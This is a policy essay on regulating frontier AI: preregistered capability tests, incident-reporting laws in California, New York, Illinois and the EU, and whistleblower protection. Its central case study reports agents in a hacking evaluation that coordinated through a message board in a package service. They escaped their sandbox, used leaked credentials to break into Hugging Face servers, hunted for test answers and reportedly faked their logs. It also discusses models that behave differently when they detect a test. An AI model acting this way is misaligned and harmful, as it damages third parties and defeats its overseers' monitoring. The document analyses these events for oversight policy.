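Imagine a developer that wants to know whether its next model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Before testing, it files the following entry with a regulator:

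| Item | What the developer registers | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release version, and a copy trained not to refuse requests | Testing a cautious variant and selling another |
| Tests | 200 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures; a planning task marked by virologists | Dropping a test after a bad score |
| Effort to draw out capabilities | Web search, six methods of prompting and 400 hours of specialists' time | Giving the model little help and reporting that it failed |
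| Pass mark | Below 40% on the questions with every method; virologists judge the plan unworkable | Moving the mark after seeing the scores |
| Reporting | Every run, including abandoned ones, within 30 days | Publishing the best of many runs |

The six prompting methods produce scores of 31%, 34%, 36%, 38%, 39% and 47% on the laboratory questions. Without the entry, the developer could report the first score or the average, 37.5%, and either would look like a pass. The registered rule counts the highest score, so the model fails and the developer must add safeguards before release. The highest score is the right one to use because a criminal could also try several methods and keep the one that worked.

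This rule will sometimes fail a safe model. If such a model had a 5% chance of exceeding the mark with each of the six methods, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one test about 26% of the time. The developer could therefore register a second step, in which it repeats any failed test with new questions. If the developer thought the model had found the answers online during the sixth run, it could say so and run the test again, but it would have to report both scores.

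*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, already includes part of this. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits biology, where the questions themselves may be hazardous. A public entry could show that a test exists and when its results are due, while the regulator holds the details.

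A developer could still cheat by running the test in secret and registering it only after learning that the model would pass. This is much easier than in medicine because one engineer can run an AI test overnight, while a clinical trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. The best defence is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that this is practical. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards. Regulators could also require developers to keep computing logs that would reveal unregistered runs.

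Developers run too many small tests during training to register them all. Medicine has the same problem. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register fall outside the US reporting law, including small first trials of new drugs. An AI rule could require registration only for tests a developer uses to justify releasing a model or using it internally. To prevent the concealment of bad results from exempt tests, developers would also have to report any result above the danger threshold, even if the test was unregistered.

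### Outdated tests, suspicious models and box-ticking

An obvious objection to writing AI tests into law is that they go out of date within months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so a legislature that wrote particular tests into a statute would probably choose some badly. It could instead write into law the question the tests must answer and let a technical agency update the tests. The EPA maintains its list of alternatives to animal testing this way, and added 13 methods in June 2026 without a new statute. The objection applies less to registration, which requires a developer to commit to a test but does not require experts to agree first on the best one.

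Models that recognise a test and behave differently are harder to deal with. A fixed public test makes this problem worse, since its questions may end up in the data used to train later models. The developer can keep the questions secret and register a digital fingerprint of them, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a question. It can also register how it will check whether the model suspected it was being tested, and report how often the model did. These steps make the problem harder to hide but do not solve it. If a model often suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

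Fixed lists can also encourage box-ticking. A developer might run the required tests competently and ignore an odd result that fits none of them. This is why the FDA can demand a new study when a warning sign appears after approval, and an AI regulator would need the same power alongside a list. A minimum list is still worth having because without one a developer can leave out even the obvious tests.

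### Industry money at arm's length

Some important questions would never appear on a list of tests for a single model. A week of testing before release can't establish whether chatbots deepen delusions over several years, or whether a high score on a biology test predicts success in a real laboratory. Developers have the money to research these questions, but they also have good commercial reasons not to.

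The Health Effects Institute in Boston was set up to handle this problem for air pollution. Since 1980 the EPA and the makers of cars and engines have each provided about half of its core funding. Its board is independent of the sponsors, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses the projects, and another, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes all its findings, whether or not they suit the sponsors.

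Its best-known test came in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health information. The researchers gave the institute access instead, and in 2000 its independent team largely confirmed the results. Carmakers had helped pay for work that strengthened the case for regulating vehicle pollution, whereas the lawyers who steered the Council for Tobacco Research's projects would be very unlikely to have allowed such work.

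A compulsory levy on frontier developers, with matching public money, could fund an AI version. A levy of one dollar for every $10,000 of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with revenue of $100 billion. Developers could suggest topics but could not choose researchers, stop a study or delay publication. If such a body had existed for social media, it could have run a better study after Meta stopped its own, Project Mercury.

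In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pays for outside research, but the companies contribute voluntarily and can stop. A levy would make the funding more secure. The researchers would also need access to models and usage data, whereas the air pollution scientists could often measure the air themselves.

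## Incident reporting

Accidents reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Unless the law requires a company to report an accident, the company can quietly fix the fault and leave other companies to repeat the mistake.

The United States has no general reporting system for AI accidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that developers have no broad duty under US law to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, but those laws do not address whether an AI agent caused the leak or could do so again.

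### From detection to lessons learned

A reporting system has seven steps. Someone has to detect the event and decide whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, a reporting deadline starts. The company then writes a report with the required contents and sends it to a named recipient. Someone investigates, and the lessons reach other companies that could have the same accident.

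A company can conceal an event at almost any stage of the reporting process. It can leave part of its operations unmonitored, interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, claim to have discovered the event later than it did, or omit the worst fact from its report. The authorities can also make a good report useless by filing it where nobody will read it.

### What the laws count as an incident

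California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a critical safety incident. In AGORA's copy of the California act, it covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
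- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights of a dangerous model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt.

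Earlier versions of the California and New York laws covered more incidents. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". New York's original text, as summarised by the National Law Review, covered the theft or escape of model weights and any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". Lawmakers dropped that wording when they aligned the act with California's.

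The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) discusses in an alert on the European Commission's draft guidance. The term means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition also requires harm, but its threshold is far lower, because one death is enough and the AI system need only have contributed indirectly.

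The deadlines differ more than the American definitions do. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, describes New York's rules. The Illinois rules are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and the Illinois Senate Democrats gave the same deadlines when the governor signed the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
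| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code of practice, learning that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
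| Recipient | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for the developer to delay a report by calling its investigation unfinished. California's law does not specify how sure a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident.

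### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but the models could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

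The trouble had started during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

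On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day the agents built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. They also found another way onto the internet and searched there for the answers to their test. On 10 July one agent found publicly visible credentials of 14 Hugging Face users online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined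 the attack.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI made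 its role public on 21 July.

In that first post, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the message board or the warning signs of May and June. It described one of the models involved as "pre-release", then explained a week later that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI published the full account on 26 August, 36 days after the first post, and conceded in it that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

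### Applying the state definition

Three of the four categories do not apply. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but loss of control counts under the law only if it hurts someone.

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the break-in might meet some parts of the remaining category, deception, but was far less likely to meet all of them.

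Arnold and Llerena thought the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task without hiding anything, and in July the public had no evidence either way. In late August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is much closer to deception than getting around a restriction, so the case that the agents used deceptive techniques is stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

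Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception as covering only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not an escape from the sandbox or an attack on another company. Their reading fits the text better. If any hacking test were enough, a developer could exempt almost anything its agents did by giving them a hacking task first. The exception also could not cover the message board's first weeks, when the agents were in training.

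Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far short of a disaster on the scale the law describes. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no greater danger. A company could still argue that the incident only exposed a risk that already existed.

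California decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended the act to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair description of the statute, but this was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

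As Arnold and Llerena argue, the definition requires a developer to know things that only an investigation could establish, such as whether an agent was deceiving anyone and what its behaviour implies about future disasters. A report is supposed to help answer these questions. A developer that hasn't investigated can honestly say it doesn't know whether it has anything to report.

Even under a broader definition, the deadline would depend on when the reporting period began. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the activity on Hugging Face's servers, the report would have been due by 4 August in California and 23 July in New York. If it began with the alarm on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before agents ran code on those servers. A regulator that received that report could have asked why the run was still going, though it might have done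 nothing.

### OpenAI's notice to the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents.

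The break-in does not clearly meet the act's definition. Nobody was hurt, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, so the break-in would have to qualify as harm to property or as a breach of rights such as data protection. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July.

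The act probably leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally, because its duties apply mainly to models on the EU market. The research prototype that led the attack was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale, although the agents ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get. If only unreleased models carried out a future break-in, the developer would have a stronger argument that it did not have to report it to the EU.

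The vagueness has already caused trouble. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office. It adds that the act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki, and a Commission spokesman used the occasion to warn companies that such reports are "not just a tick-box".

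The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, after the break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, while lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches.

### What a report leaves out: Cruise

The American laws require little detail in incident reports. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more "may" correct its report but does not have to.

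Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, showed how much a short statement can omit. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Federal rules gave Cruise one day to report the crash, and it met the deadline. Its report described the collision but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At those meetings, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not describe it aloud, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it.

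California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

Regulators learned fairly quickly what Cruise had left out of its report because it was on video and they could demand the footage. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to demand a developer's logs. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably cover a report like Cruise's, but someone would first have to discover the omission.

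A better form would include specific questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest several, including how long the developer took to detect the incident, how it contained the model and whether it had seen anything similar before. The last question would have required OpenAI to mention what happened in May and June. A developer could still lie, but it could not leave the subject out.

### A database nobody could see: medical devices

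Medical device manufacturers have to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could do so if it happened again. The agency publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers use to look for patterns.

From the late 1990s, the FDA also let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. The aim was sensible, since thousands of near-identical reports take time to process and the agency learns little from them. But the FDA put the summaries in a separate database that the public could not see and many doctors did not know existed.

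In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit news service, revealed that since 2016 the FDA had received at least 1.1 million medical device reports that went into a hidden database instead of MAUDE, its public one. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, MAUDE showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of that year's stapler reports. The FDA ended the hidden reporting programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports.

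These manufacturers had mostly done what the regulator asked, but the way the regulator stored the reports concealed them. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. There are good reasons to keep a report confidential while other companies can still be attacked in the same way. But the summaries also have to show when one kind of failure has suddenly become common, and they can't if the states remove every useful detail.

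### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

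The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 for reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. It removes names and other identifying details, has at least two analysts read every report, and issues alerts about hazards. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional rule violation, but not for a crime, a deliberate violation or an accident.

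NASA has received more than two million safety reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. This is strong evidence that people will report near misses if they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also cannot show how common a hazard is.

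A pilot who reports a mistake protects a personal licence and rarely harms the airline, whereas an AI developer that reports a near miss exposes itself to lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from customers. NASA's promise to remove names would offer little protection in an industry with so few frontier developers. If a report described a swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face, everyone would know which company had sent it. Voluntary reporting might work better for individual engineers, with companies under a separate duty to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a similar mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

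### How widely to cast the net

The first two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief would change the definition of a reportable incident. Developers would have to report near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The alarm of 27 June would then have been reportable, because agents had escaped their restrictions but had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

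The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued for a narrow duty to report incidents in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It warned that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could miss the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It would leave near misses to voluntary channels, such as the agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another.

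The volume of reports could be large. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000 as suspicious. That makes 100 flags a day, or 36,500 a year, more than a third of the number of safety reports NASA receives annually from all of American aviation. Most would be false alarms or trivial cheating, and a small state office could not read them all.

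A definition of a reportable incident can be broad without being vague. California's is narrow, yet so unclear that lawyers disagree about how it applies to the best-documented AI incident to date. Requiring a report whenever a model gains access to a computer or network that its developer did not authorise it to use would cover more events. It would also be easier to apply, because engineers can usually check a log for such access without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. For less serious events, developers could report monthly counts by type, with a full report if any count doubled. The FDA's experience suggests those counts should be public.

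The Forum's voluntary alternative is harder to defend as a safeguard against concealment. Companies can learn a great deal from one another this way, and they may speak more frankly with no regulator present. But a company can hide an incident by not sharing it, and neither the public nor an affected outsider such as Hugging Face would know. Voluntary sharing also depends on communication inside each company. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

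In August OpenAI, a member of the Forum, asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI would define these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki, which anyone could edit, or the early activity that stayed inside OpenAI's own network. The monitoring duty may be the more valuable part. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the evaluations involved in the attack. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging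 Face.

The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for analysis. Its concern is justified, since even OpenAI's first account needed correcting within a week. The usual solution is two reports. Where reporting quickly would interfere with containing the incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at once and a fuller report after the developer has dealt with it. This works only if the second report is compulsory, but the three state laws only allow an amended one.

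Kara's other recommendations concern what happens after an incident is discovered. One is to specify which data developers must preserve. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, though it had kept a copy of the old storage. Another developer might clean up just as quickly and keep no copy, without meaning to hide evidence. A rule could require developers to retain agents' logs, their written reasoning and the exact version of the model for, say, a year after any security alarm.

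He also calls for more reliable ways to tell which company's agent did something. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not name the model behind it. The two companies matched the attack to the model four days later, only because both were investigating and compared their findings. Developers could give each agent a traceable identifier, but an agent that steals someone else's credentials may act without its own identifier. Developers would also need to keep records that let them check quickly whether one of their agents was behind an unexplained attack.

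Serious incidents and near misses would go to independent investigators. After the break-in, OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate, and it set the limits of their inquiry. Aviation again offers a model, since the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without needing the airline's consent and can demand records and testimony. An AI equivalent would need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies they would be investigating.

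To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, rules that would shield a developer from some penalties if it reported promptly. Aviation's protection covers only accidental violations, and an AI version would need a similar limit so that a company could not excuse reckless conduct by reporting it. Investigators would also need to remain free to use evidence they obtained independently of the report.

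The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix the failure, regulators check whether they did, and the lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, so several companies had been having the same kind of problem without the others knowing, much as United and TWA had in 1974. California's annual summaries begin in January 2027 and cover only the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not a critical safety incident, so the first summary does not have to include it.

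## Whistleblower protection

A company can rarely hide an incident from the staff who dealt with it, even if it hides the incident from the state. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, a fact the company left out of its crash report. Staff also know about unpublished test results, and they know when a manager has rejected a proposed test, which an incident form would not reveal.

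Whistleblower laws try to make it safe for employees to pass such information on. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that these laws cost companies very little, since a company complies by not punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing. A whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report and to whom. It also has to settle how an employee proves retaliation and what they can recover, whether they can stay anonymous, whether they can receive a reward, and whether they can sign away the right to report in a contract, which is where the dispute in AI began.

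### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to reveal confidential information (non-disclosure) or criticise the company (non-disparagement). The terms would have barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it.

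Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, or nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed.

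Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. But its promises did not bind other developers, and Bullock and Arnold note that the law that allowed the contracts did not change.

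### Dangers that break no law

The letter's main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". California's general law, for example, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them.

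Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an invented case, written before California passed SB 53. A routine safety test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, can carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test. At the time, it was doubtful that this conduct broke any law, so an employee who reported it to the government in confidence and then lost their job might have had no claim.

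SB 53 closes part of this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break a promise in its safety framework or lie about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports either is now reporting a violation of the law. But the damage in the example is far below what the act counts as catastrophic, so the company might still have done nothing illegal unless the attacks could also cause mass casualties.

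The law already protects people in other industries who report dangers that break no law. Federal law covers railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of dangers to public health or safety in any industry. The table compares how three sets of rules treat such reports about AI.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
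| Status | In force since January 2026 | Full AI Act coverage since August 2026 | Proposed |
| People protected | All employees for breaches of law; only risk staff for lawful dangers | Employees, contractors, former staff, board members, volunteers and some relatives | Current and former employees; contractors in at least one version |
| What they may report | Breaches of law; dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers; flaws that could let someone steal AI technology |
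| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Justice Department, Congress, managers |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Set by each country | Job back, double back pay |
| Anonymity | Internal channel at large developers | AI Office channel | No new channel |
| Rewards | None | None required | None |
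| Contracts | Developers may not use contracts that block protected reports | Workers cannot waive their rights | Waivers and forced arbitration have no effect |

### Two levels of protection in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, as enacted, gives extra rights to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Only they may report a danger that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds the definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, because the harmful theft of a model's weights is one kind of critical safety incident, or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks. Employees have to guess which reading a court would choose before they report anything.

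The danger must also be specific and substantial, and result from a catastrophic risk as defined in the act. A danger that a model might kill 40 people would not qualify. LawAI points out that New York law protects warnings about significant harm to a single person.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the attorney general about the alarm of 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. To report it as a danger, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents could cause a disaster as large as the act requires. That would have been hard to show, since Cal OES later decided that OpenAI did not have to report even the completed break-in. The engineer would have been safer reporting that OpenAI had breached its own framework, if the framework had promised controls that the company was not using.

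Retaliation is difficult to prove because employers rarely admit to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her concerns had nothing to do with the decision. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

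SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the court must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak without such an order. These rules apply only to reports the law protects. Child safety is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the executive would have needed to report a suspected breach of some law to be protected.

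The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. Kokotajlo's equity was worth at least 170 times the maximum fine. LawAI expects that such a fine would not deter any employer, though a lawsuit for damages might.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must update anyone who makes a report every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. A developer might still work out who made a report, especially if only a few people could have known the information, and LawAI notes that the act does not expressly forbid trying to identify the person. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's hotline, where a caller's identity must be kept confidential during the initial review.

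An official who receives a report may also be unable to do much about it. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the reported danger doesn't involve a violation of the law. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised summaries of reports from covered employees each year.

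The act protects staff only at frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI counted two companies publicly known to meet the act's definition, OpenAI and xAI.

### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as every employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, lawmakers narrowed the protection to employees with the specified safety duties.

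The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors from the act's protections among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. It noted that the act would therefore not protect outside auditors or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that the final version covered only certain workers and kinds of threat.

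SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a foreseeable catastrophic risk, and all employees can report a suspected breach of the law whether or not it has hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it reported that, in most cases, employees would have to wait until someone had been hurt. The complaint about contractors is much stronger, because AI developers rely on them for safety testing and neither SB 53 nor California's general law protects them.

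Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a balance between protecting the public and companies. If too many people could claim protection, he said, more of them might misuse it, and developers worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. Business groups had argued that California's existing law was enough and that terms such as "substantial danger" were too subjective.

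Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall many of the details. His spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

Gandhi's worry about secrets is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to exclude contractors. A contractor who tests a model does not necessarily know more secrets than an employee doing the same job. If the protections covered contractors, they could make protected reports only to the same officials and managers as employees. The exclusion also lets a developer reduce the number of potential whistleblowers by giving sensitive tests to contractors.

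### The EU directive and the AI Office

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, volunteers, former staff and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. LawAI thinks the lack of family protection in SB 53 could strongly discourage reports in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Under the directive, if an employee suffers harm after making a report, the employer must show that it had another good reason for its actions. The employee does not have to prove that the report caused the harm. Employees may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger, which SB 53 does not expressly allow.

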